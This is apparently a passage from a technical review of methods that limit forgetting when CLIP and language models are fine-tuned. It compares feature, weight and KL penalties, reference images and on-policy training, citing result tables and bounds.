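NuSA-CL took 1.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 47.2 for ZSCL. Plain LoRA, with no penalty, scored higher on Transfer than full fine-tuning with distillation on outside data, which scored 58.9. Limiting the number of trainable parameters can therefore prevent a lot of forgetting by itself. The restriction to weak directions also has to last throughout training. MiLoRA, a variant that starts in those directions but can leave them, scored 62.8, slightly below plain LoRA.

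These results show that zero-shot accuracy on this benchmark can stay close to the original without reference data. They are not direct evidence that a penalty on task images preserves it, because NuSA-CL and LoRA don't use one. Other methods avoid the question by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. *CMAP* (2026), for example, freezes both encoders and trains a separate set of prompt vectors for each task.

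*KeepLoRA* (2026) confines LoRA's updates to a residual subspace. Its KeepLoRA+ version has the highest Transfer score among the methods that update CLIP without reference data, at 69.9, half a point above the original CLIP. The whole gain comes from MNIST, where training on earlier tasks raised zero-shot accuracy from 59.4% to 65.4%. KeepLoRA+ averages 70.4% on the other nine datasets, compared with 70.5% for the original CLIP.

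## Vision models regularised with generated features or outside images

Several later methods still penalise drift but try to compute the penalty on more varied inputs, from artificial features, which take almost no compute to generate, to large collections of photographs. Most also change how they measure drift or which earlier model they imitate, so a better score alone does not show that variety helped.

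### Matching neighbourhoods instead of points

Huang and colleagues designed Proxy-FDA to improve on LDIFS, the feature penalty on task images. They argue that comparing each image's old and new features separately is too strict and ignores which images lie near each other. Suppose three images have feature vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 10° and 40°. Rotating all three by 30° preserves the angles between them, so a new linear classifier would work as well as before, but the average squared movement is 0.27. Moving only the second vector, from 10° to 30°, changes its nearest neighbour from the first image to the third, but the average is only 0.04. A point-by-point penalty would therefore be almost seven times as large for the harmless rotation as for the change of neighbour.

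The basic method, FDA (feature distribution alignment), works on the task images as follows:

1. Build a batch of 64 images, with four from each of 16 classes whose features lie close together.
2. For each image, use the pre-trained model's features to find its nearest neighbours in the batch. The number of neighbours is more than four, so that they include other classes.
3. Train the new features to keep these neighbours close and the remaining images apart.

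If $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the new features of images $i$ and $j$, and $B$ is the batch size, the penalty for image $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\log\left(1 + e^{\,w_{ij}(b - c_{ij}/\tau)}\right)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is the old cosine similarity if $j$ is a neighbour of $i$, and its negative otherwise. Training also adjusts $\tau$ and $b$. Neighbourhoods that cross class boundaries can carry information that the labels lack. In CLIP's features, for instance, white French bulldogs lie near white miniature poodles, and preserving that neighbourhood helps preserve the model's sensitivity to colour.

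The LDIFS penalty is smallest at the pre-trained features, whereas the FDA penalty keeps falling as neighbours move closer together than they originally were. FDA therefore tightens the old groupings as well as preserving them, which may be one reason accuracy on other datasets rises.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same ten tasks as Mukhoti and colleagues. The table gives linear probe accuracy on the task and the average change on other datasets.

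| Method | Task accuracy (%) | Change on other datasets | Change after SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.90 | −4.37 | −11.12 |
| Weight penalty | 90.69 | +0.29 | −2.11 |
| LDIFS | 91.66 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| FDA | 91.86 | +1.39 | +0.67 |
| Proxy-FDA | 91.82 | +1.54 | +0.92 |

FDA without proxies beats LDIFS by 0.53 points and Proxy-FDA beats it by 0.68, so most of the gain came without more varied inputs. The new distance is probably the cause, but the experiment does not fully isolate it. FDA also changes which images appear together in a batch, and Huang and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight and the number of neighbours for each dataset, whereas the LDIFS results use one weight for every task.

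We also cannot infer zero-shot accuracy from these results, because the FDA penalty depends only on the angles between image vectors. The image vectors could all rotate together away from the text vectors without changing the penalty.

### What the proxies add

Proxies are artificial features that a small network generates during training. For each image, the network mixes the features of the image's neighbours and outputs several weighted averages, then does the same for the non-neighbours. A separate loss trains the network to make the proxies differ from one another while resembling the group they came from. The proxies then enter the FDA penalty as additional neighbours and non-neighbours, raising the effective batch size from 64 to about 90. Proxy-FDA lengthens fine-tuning by 17%, compared with 7% for FDA alone.

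The comparison between FDA and Proxy-FDA isolates the effect of the proxies, which added only 0.15 points on average, although the change was positive on all ten tasks. Huang and colleagues also tested the proxies with only 16 labelled images per class, training just a few prompt vectors. In these tests, 64 real images with proxies worked better than 88 real images without them. Random averages of features were less diverse than the learned proxies and helped less. Methods that generate unusual features near class boundaries produced the least diverse features and the worst results.

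However, proxies are mixtures of the task images' features, not new inputs to the encoder, and their training signal reaches the encoder only through those images. If a change to the encoder doesn't alter its features for any task image, it doesn't alter the proxies either. Mixing the features of satellite photographs therefore cannot test how the encoder responds to a traffic sign. Huang and colleagues expected outside images to cost more and to differ in distribution from the task, and left them to future work.

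### Which distance tracks forgetting

Huang and colleagues also compared two measures of drift during training on EuroSAT. The L2 distance compares each image's old and new features, while the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) measures the least movement needed to turn the set of old features into the set of new ones, taking clusters into account. If two images in the same cluster swap features, the L2 distance rises but OTDD does not.

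Methods with less drift, measured by either L2 distance or OTDD, generally forgot less. The exception was that FDA and Proxy-FDA forgot less than LDIFS despite a larger L2 distance. Their OTDD was lower than that of LDIFS, so Huang and colleagues conclude that OTDD is the better indicator of forgetting. This evidence covers a few methods on one task, and the two measures gave different rankings only for methods designed to preserve structure.

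Xia's 96 runs of ordinary fine-tuning show a much smaller difference between the two measures. The distance that individual image vectors moved had rank correlations of −0.92 and −0.94 with retained zero-shot accuracy in the two sets of runs. The correlations for CKA, which compares patterns of similarity, were only slightly stronger, and a statistical test on the first set found no significant difference between the measures. The findings may differ because Xia tested zero-shot accuracy with a frozen text encoder. Rotating all the image vectors then reduces accuracy, and a point-by-point distance detects the rotation but CKA does not. Such a rotation does not affect a linear probe, which Huang and colleagues used.

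### The same penalty on task images and on ImageNet

Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of task images with outside images in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned SigLIP and TIPS, two image–text models similar to CLIP, for fine-grained retrieval. For example, given a photograph of a product that did not appear in training, the model must find other photographs of the same product.

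Their method combines the weight penalty with a feature penalty on the last layer, computed on ImageNet photographs. Batches of ImageNet images alternate with batches from the task. The old model's features for the ImageNet images never change, so the researchers computed them once beforehand instead of running the frozen model during training.

The table shows results for SigLIP after training on online products. The first two columns give mean average precision for image retrieval, which is high when correct images appear near the top of the results. The third gives the percentage of searches between images and captions in which the first result is correct.

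| Method | Products | Other image datasets | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 | 50.9 | 68.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.9 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| Weight penalty | 74.7 | 47.9 | 60.8 |
| Feature penalty on product images | 69.5 | 49.5 | 65.7 |
| Feature penalty on ImageNet | 75.9 | 50.7 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet and weight penalties together | 75.8 | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 65.4 | 50.8 | 66.8 |

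Applying the feature penalty to ImageNet instead of product images improved product retrieval by 6.4 points, but retrieval on other image datasets by only 1.2 and caption retrieval by 0.9. The penalty on product images had already prevented more than three quarters of the loss in both caption retrieval and retrieval on other image datasets. Outside images therefore helped mainly by letting the model learn the task more freely. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on CLIP, ImageNet images likewise improved accuracy on tasks already trained but not on future ones.

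Ypsilantis and colleagues report overall scores of 61.6 for product images and 67.3 for ImageNet, which exaggerate the difference. By their formula, the first score should be about 63.5, the average of its components.

This experiment holds the distance and the teacher fixed, but the comparison still favours ImageNet somewhat. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty on a mixture of product retrieval and retrieval on held-out ImageNet images, and ImageNet is also among the other image datasets in the test. They also penalised only the last layer, which Mukhoti and colleagues had found much less effective on task images than penalising five points in the network.

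An engineer who trains only on task images may still need other images to decide how strong the feature penalty should be. Ypsilantis and colleagues note that a weight of zero gave the best result on product retrieval, so choosing the weight by that result alone would have switched the penalty off. Mukhoti and colleagues, though, had used the same procedure and chosen a fairly strict penalty.

When the weight penalty was used alone in a test on photographs of food, retrieval deteriorated quickly at every penalty strength that still let the model learn about products. Adding the weight penalty to the ImageNet penalty raised the overall score only from 67.3 to 67.5. In ZSCL, however, the weight penalty had been the most valuable addition to distillation. Ypsilantis and colleagues suggest that weight penalties perform differently here because the fine-tuning tasks differ.

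The combined method preserved the match between images and text without using any text in training. Across five fine-tuning datasets and both models, caption retrieval fell by at most 2.4 points in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, TIPS fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals lost 4.8 points, compared with 35.6 under plain fine-tuning. The text encoder stays frozen, so keeping the image vectors in place on varied photographs is largely enough to keep the two encoders aligned.

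### Generated reference images

Outside photographs are easy to obtain for general subjects but not always for the tasks a model learned earlier, so Wu and colleagues generate images instead. Their method, GIFT, prompts the image generator Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by a class name, drawn at random from ImageNet's classes and those of all earlier tasks. It generates 1,000 images before each new task and discards them afterwards.

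Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the images by changing only their source, keeping the losses and the teacher fixed. They used Zheng and colleagues' sequence of eleven tasks, which measures zero-shot accuracy on future tasks (Transfer) and final accuracy on all tasks (Last).

| Reference images | Number per task | Transfer | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 69.0 | 84.0 |
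| Generated from ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 68.3 | 83.7 |
| Generated from ImageNet and earlier tasks' class names | 1,000 | 68.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 3,000 | 69.3 | 84.7 |
| Generated from ImageNet class names | 3,000 | 69.0 | 84.1 |
| Generated from ImageNet and earlier tasks' class names | 3,000 | 69.1 | 84.9 |

Real photographs did slightly better than generated images of the same classes. But a generator can also produce images of classes from earlier tasks, and using these raised Last by 1.3 points with 1,000 images and by 0.8 with 3,000. The differences in Transfer are too small to conclude much from, since changing the generator's settings moved it between 68.2 and 69.2.

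GIFT beat ZSCL, which uses 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and Wu and colleagues present this as evidence for using generated images. But a version of GIFT that used only 1,000 real photographs also beat ZSCL, so GIFT's losses and training settings must account for part of the lead.

Wu and colleagues report that the generator draws digits poorly and that many of its textures and satellite images are unsatisfactory. At the end of the sequence, the full method still had 97.3% accuracy on the satellite-image dataset EuroSAT, less than two points below separate fine-tuning.

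The full method's average zero-shot accuracy (its Transfer score) was 69.3, almost equal to the original CLIP's, but only because accuracy on MNIST rose by 10.5 points, a larger gain than KeepLoRA+ made there. On the other nine datasets, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, with losses of 7.0 points on cars and 5.5 on EuroSAT.

*LoRA-Loop* (2025) criticises GIFT for assuming that generated images match the real task data, and fine-tunes the generator on each task to bring them closer. A mismatch can do more damage when the images come with labels than in distillation, where the earlier model supplies the target for whatever the image shows. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) examines images produced by model inversion, which optimises an image until a network assigns it to a chosen class. When the images were optimised only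 for classification, their features drifted away from those of real images, and training on them reduced both CLIP's accuracy on earlier tasks and its zero-shot accuracy.

*Decomposing and Composing* (2026) uses neither outside nor generated images and restricts the updates to small components within a single LoRA module. On the same kind of sequence, it reports scores 0.9 points higher on Transfer and 2.0 points higher on Last than the best earlier methods, in a comparison that includes ZSCL and GIFT. Generated images are therefore not needed to reach these scores, but because the method changes how the model learns, this result does not show what reference images would add to it.

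### What a reference set must contain

It seems to matter little which large, general collection the outside images come from. *Select and Distill* (2024) trained CLIP on eight fine-grained tasks in sequence, with a feature penalty on outside images. The table shows the largest drop in zero-shot accuracy on each task before CLIP was trained on it, averaged over those tasks, and the final accuracy on all eight. Conceptual Captions 12M is a collection of captioned web images.

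| Reference set | Images | Zero-shot loss (points) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 2.12 | 84.18 |
| Conceptual Captions 12M | 10,000 | 2.17 | 83.84 |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 1.55 | 84.48 |
| Conceptual Captions 12M | 100,000 | 1.88 | 84.48 |
| ImageNet | 200,000 | 1.11 | 84.80 |
| Conceptual Captions 12M | 200,000 | 1.25 | 84.99 |

Ypsilantis and colleagues found a larger difference when they replaced ImageNet with a similarly sized subset of LAION, another web collection. The overall score fell from 67.5 to 65.5. LAION has no class labels, so they still used ImageNet images to tune the method, and ImageNet was also part of the test. The two-point gap is therefore weak evidence that ImageNet is better.

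The number of reference images needed probably depends on what else constrains the model. In *Select and Distill*, going from 10,000 to 200,000 ImageNet images nearly halved the zero-shot loss. Wu and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 1,000 generated images, but their runs also included a weight penalty, which can limit changes that don't show up on a small reference set.

A general collection does not protect everything a model has learned since pre-training. When Wu and colleagues left the names of aircraft types out of their prompts, the model forgot more of its earlier training on aircraft, and the same happened with cars. The teacher must also have been trained on the earlier tasks. *Select and Distill* compared teachers on the same ImageNet images. Copying the original CLIP gave an average loss of 5.26 points on earlier tasks and 2.51 points in zero-shot accuracy. Copying the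 latest model instead reduced the loss on earlier tasks to 2.63 points but raised the zero-shot loss to 3.36.

Choosing between the two teachers for each image reduced the losses to 1.70 and 1.55. The method favours the latest model when the two teachers' features differ strongly, since this suggests the image resembles an earlier task. After training on aircraft, the average distance between the teachers' features was 1.06 on aircraft photographs and at most 0.17 on the seven other datasets. The method works only if the reference set contains some images like those in the earlier tasks. *Select and Distill* warns that it may fail for subjects such as medical images, which general collections rarely include.

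Ypsilantis and colleagues also argue against an earlier method's practice of choosing outside images that resemble the current task. But their published ablation tests only the task's own images, so it does not show that similar images from elsewhere would hinder learning as much.

Images that cover many broad subjects may also fail to preserve finer distinctions. Before CLIP was trained on cars, its accuracy on them averaged 60.1% with ZSCL and 57.7% with GIFT, down from 64.7% originally. Both methods drew on ImageNet's classes, which include broad types such as convertibles and sports cars, but the test requires the exact make and model. Neither paper tested whether adding photographs of specific car models would prevent this loss.

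## Language models and whether drift on the new task predicts forgetting

The KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to a task's prompts measures how far a language model has drifted on that task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argued in *RL's Razor* that this divergence accurately predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. If so, limiting drift on the task might protect abilities that the task never exercises, without reference data.

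As with Xia's results on CLIP, a correlation alone would not justify that conclusion, because more aggressive training can increase both drift and forgetting. A stronger claim is that, among models that have learned the task equally well, choosing one that drifted less reduces forgetting. A further claim is that adding a KL penalty on the task's prompts is a good way to get such a model. The evidence for the correlation is much better than the evidence that the penalty works.

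### Fixed answers and the model's own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues started by comparing two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce fixed answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. This training is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model in its current state.

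The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They ran reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning dozens of times each, with different settings, to compare the best trade-offs each could reach between learning the new task and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved scores on the new task with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but caused much more forgetting, and in maths even small gains came with a sharp loss. None of the reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty.

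### ParityMNIST

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than were practical with a language model, so they built a small version of the problem called ParityMNIST. The network is given an image of a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity counts as a correct answer. For an image of a 4, it can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, just as many different texts can solve a maths problem.

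The network has two hidden layers and ten outputs. The researchers pre-trained it on 500 digits and 500 pictures from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing in ten classes, with an extra input to indicate which task a picture belongs to. The label for each digit was a random digit of the right parity. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured its loss of accuracy on clothing. The fine-tuning runs taught different correct answers:

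- One set of labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.
- Another used 0 or 4 at random for even digits, and 1 or 5 for odd digits.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity, either with or without a KL penalty.
- "Oracle" labels came from the distribution that is always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the pre-trained network's own probabilities.

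These solutions can be equally accurate but differ greatly in drift. Suppose the pre-trained network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a 4. If the fine-tuned network does the same, it is always right and the KL divergence is zero. If it instead gives 0.96 to the digit 0 and 0.01 to each of the other even digits, it is still always right, but the divergence is about 2.1.

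With about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training, forgetting on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence on digits. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. The two sets of arbitrary labels gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but they lay on the same curve. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

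| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence weighted by the old probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL divergence weighted by the new probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
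| Change in internal activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |

Weighting each parameter's change by its importance requires inputs from the old task, yet this measure predicted forgetting much less well than a KL divergence computed on digits alone. Shenfeld and colleagues found that activation change related to forgetting along a different curve for each training objective. This result is relevant to feature penalties, which limit activation change. Xia found a much closer relation between feature movement and forgetting in CLIP, but those runs did not compare different training objectives or different correct labels for the same images.

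The oracle labels provide evidence that drift causes forgetting, because the researchers chose the amount of drift. Networks trained on these labels had a better trade-off than all others, including those trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off, which suggests that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm.

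Two features of ParityMNIST probably make the effect stronger than it would be in practice. The pre-training labels were random digits of the right parity, so a network that had learned them well would give all five digits of that parity similar probabilities. Oracle labels drawn from those probabilities would be nearly the same as the pre-training labels, and fine-tuning on them would teach the network little. The two tasks also share the same ten outputs. Teaching the network to answer 0 for every even digit suppresses outputs that also represent kinds of clothing, so drift on digits can directly cause errors on clothing.

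### The correlation in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic relating forgetting to drift on the new task in language models, with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and point out that its errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show whether noise or a missing cause weakened the fit.

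They also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks. On a scale where 1 means the same paragraphs remain close to one another, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and a supervised model with similar task accuracy scored 0.56. The model that drifted less on the task had therefore also changed less on unrelated text.

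Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker relation. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average loss of accuracy on the tasks a model had not trained on, including maths and two safety benchmarks. For the two smallest models, they also estimated KL divergence on 100 examples from the new task's evaluation set. Each cell below gives the divergence, then the loss in percentage points.

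| Model and task | Supervised, own earlier answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
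| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across all 18 results. It is this low partly because divergences on Countdown are more than ten times as large as on the other tasks. Within each task, the same figures give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. KL divergence therefore predicts forgetting much better within a task than across tasks, where a larger divergence can come with a smaller loss. For example, a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown came with no loss, while 61.1 on IFEval came with a loss of 26.2 points.

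Most of the correlation between drift and forgetting within tasks comes from the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the model that drifted further forgot less. KL divergence separated mild forgetting from severe forgetting, but it predicted poorly which of two badly affected models had forgotten more.

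The most contrary figures come from Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new knowledge from either biomedical texts in the BioASQ dataset or invented news stories that contradict the models' existing knowledge. They then correlated the KL divergence per token on the training data with the loss of instruction-following and maths ability.

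| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation rests on only six fine-tuned models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The correlations, some positive and some negative, are therefore weak evidence about whether the relation holds or reverses.

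### On-policy training as an implicit constraint

Reinforcement learning tends to drift less because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. Removing the wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in proportion gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the old distribution, weighted by the new probabilities, is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the lowest divergence possible for a distribution that is always correct. If supervised training taught only the rarer answer, the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

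They extend this argument to repeated training. When answers are either right or wrong, standard reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof assumes a family of distributions with a geometry that neural networks generally lack. It also covers only drift on the new task, so the link between that drift and the loss of other abilities remains empirical.

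Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it can make wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of the two differences on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Training on fixed answers, both right and wrong, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of wrong ones.

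Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without the relative scoring. Models trained with REINFORCE generally learned less but also forgot little. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 36.4 points with supervised fine-tuning but rose slightly with both reinforcement learning algorithms.

They also tested how recent the model's own answers need to be. Training on correct answers the model generated before fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the task accuracy of training on a larger model's answers. An engineer can therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every training step.

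The failure of the older answers shows that labels close to the original model's distribution don't ensure that the trained model stays close to it. Training Llama 1B on such answers to MMLU questions produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points. The answers come from the original model's own distribution with the wrong ones removed, which Shenfeld and colleagues prove is the closest correct distribution, so they should have worked like the oracle labels in ParityMNIST. A likely reason they didn't is that the model saw at most five answers per prompt and went over them twice, so it could learn those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

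### Adding an explicit penalty

If on-policy training already limits drift, adding a KL penalty may make little difference. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with and without the penalty and found similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. They conclude that on-policy data, not the penalty, explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But GRPO caused almost no forgetting in most of these tests, so they are weaker evidence about whether a penalty could help where forgetting is severe.

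Padmanabhan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did cause substantial forgetting, and they tested adding a KL penalty to it. The table compares plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning under a penalty of strength 0.1. "Other skills" is the average change in instruction following, maths and programming, and "new knowledge" is the gain on questions about the documents, both in percentage points.

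| Model and documents | Other skills: plain | Other skills: penalty | New knowledge: plain | New knowledge: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, news | −12.2 | −1.8 | +18.2 | +10.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, news | −16.5 | −12.3 | +25.4 | +24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | −10.6 | −11.4 | +15.0 | +13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, news | −9.2 | −7.1 | +19.1 | +14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, biomedical | −5.3 | −6.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 |
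| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | −8.4 | −2.6 | +7.2 | +8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −3.3 | −7.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, biomedical | +1.6 | +0.9 | +13.2 | +9.6 |

The penalty reduced the average loss in four cases and increased it in three. In the remaining case, plain fine-tuning caused no average loss. The largest reduction was for the smallest model trained on news, but that model also learned 40% less new knowledge.

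The learning rate mattered more than the penalty in at least one case. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the rate at which models learned the most from plain fine-tuning, and used it for training with the penalty too. When they instead chose a rate that limited forgetting, Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 1.8 points on other skills after plain fine-tuning on news, and still gained 20.8 points on new knowledge. They selected that rate on the same benchmarks, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

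The paper's own method, DiSC, makes the KL divergence the main training objective instead of adding it as a penalty. A frozen copy of the original model reads the beginning of a document and predicts a later sentence. The model in training learns to match those predictions without seeing the beginning, so it has to store the beginning's content. Because the targets come from the original model, they are closer to what it would already predict than the raw text is. In the same setting, with the learning rate chosen the same way, DiSC gained 28.7 points of new knowledge and lost 3.6 points on other skills. This supports using low-drift targets, even though a penalty had worked unreliably on the same documents.

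Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tested the penalty in a setting where reinforcement learning did cause substantial forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which process images and text, on five recently published tasks in turn: medical pictures, map navigation, geometry, jigsaw-like puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks whose answers had relatively low probability under the base model, reasoning that older benchmarks may already have been in the pre-training data, which would hide forgetting.

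The table gives the average accuracy on each task just after training on it and the average on all five tasks at the end.

| Model and method | Just after training (%) | At the end (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | −11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | −6.5 |
| 4B, supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −6.5 |

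Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty does not reduce forgetting and slows learning. Their results support the claim about learning better than the claim about forgetting. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy by at least 40% in both the 2B and 4B models. It raised final accuracy by 3.7 points in the 4B model but lowered it by 2.0 points in the 2B model. They did not test the penalty on their 8B model.

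The navigation task explains the worse result in the 2B model. Without the penalty, accuracy on it reached 54.8% and fell to 17.1% by the end of the sequence; with the penalty, it reached only 25.9% and fell to 4.4%. On the other four tasks, final accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty, at 51.8% against 51.1%. The penalty therefore preserved some earlier learning but prevented the small model from learning navigation well. The theory of output penalties on task data predicts this trade-off.

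### A bound measured on the earlier task

Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures drift in the wrong place. They prove a bound on the loss of performance on an earlier task, using the drift on that task's own prompts:

$$|\eta_{\text{before}} - \eta_{\text{after}}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average reward on the earlier task, measured before and after training on a later one, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, and $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts and the earlier model's answers to them.

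The proof first bounds the difference between the two models' average rewards by $B$ times the total variation distance between their distributions over whole answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions. This divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is $H$ times their average.

The bound guarantees little unless the divergence is tiny. If rewards are 0 or 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 limits the drop in accuracy to 10 percentage points, but an average of 0.01 allows accuracy to fall from 100% to zero. Accuracy doesn't have to fall that far when the divergence is large, though, because a model can reword its answers and still be right.

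The bound gives a reason to measure drift on earlier tasks, but it doesn't prove that a penalty on the current task is useless. Luo and colleagues say that such a penalty can prevent forgetting only if the two tasks' data are close enough, which is a form of the coverage condition. They don't test this by varying how close the tasks are.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Measuring $\bar D$ requires prompts from the earlier task, so Luo and colleagues replace it with a penalty on weights. For small changes $\delta_k$ in the individual weights, and ignoring interactions between weights,

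$$\bar D \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k F_k\,\delta_k^2$$

where $F_k$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the earlier model's answers are to weight $k$. Estimating $F_k$ directly would again require the earlier prompts. Their substitute is the distance that the weight moved while the model was learning the earlier task. Under plain gradient descent with fixed statistics, the expected squared movement is proportional to $C_k F_k$, where $C_k$ depends partly on how consistently the updates push the weight in one direction.

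The substitute is rough because $C_k$ can vary a lot. Under simple assumptions, after 600 steps $C_k$ is 600 for a weight whose updates are pure noise and about 4,200 for a weight whose gradient has a correlation of only 0.1 with the reward, so two equally sensitive weights can differ sevenfold in expected squared movement. Luo and colleagues also trained with a version of Adam, which makes step sizes more similar across weights and probably removes some of the information that the argument relies on.

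The paper's method, continual policy optimisation (CPO), marks the weights that moved most during each task: the top 2.5% in each weight matrix of the 4B and 8B models, and the top 10% in the 2B model. In later tasks, it penalises the average absolute movement of all marked weights from their values at the end of the previous task. The main evidence for this choice is an ablation of four runs on the 4B model, all using GSPO, a relative of GRPO, without a KL penalty.

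| Weight penalty | Just after training (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Absolute movement of randomly chosen weights | 69.2 | 56.2 |
| Squared movement of the weights that moved most | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| Absolute movement of the weights that moved most (CPO) | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Choosing the right weights and penalising absolute movement were both necessary for the large gain. A squared penalty hardly resists small changes, because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the change does. An absolute penalty has a constant gradient, so the penalty keeps most protected weights almost exactly in place. But Luo and colleagues report only one strength for each penalty, and a stronger squared penalty might have done better.

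CPO also helped preserve abilities the model had before the sequence. The 4B model averaged 59.5% on eleven outside benchmarks before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. This is surprising, since CPO protects no weights during the first task and afterwards protects only those that mattered for the new tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that skills from the five tasks carried over to the benchmarks. Even so, accuracy on RealworldQA, a test of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4% under CPO, compared with 59.9% under GSPO.

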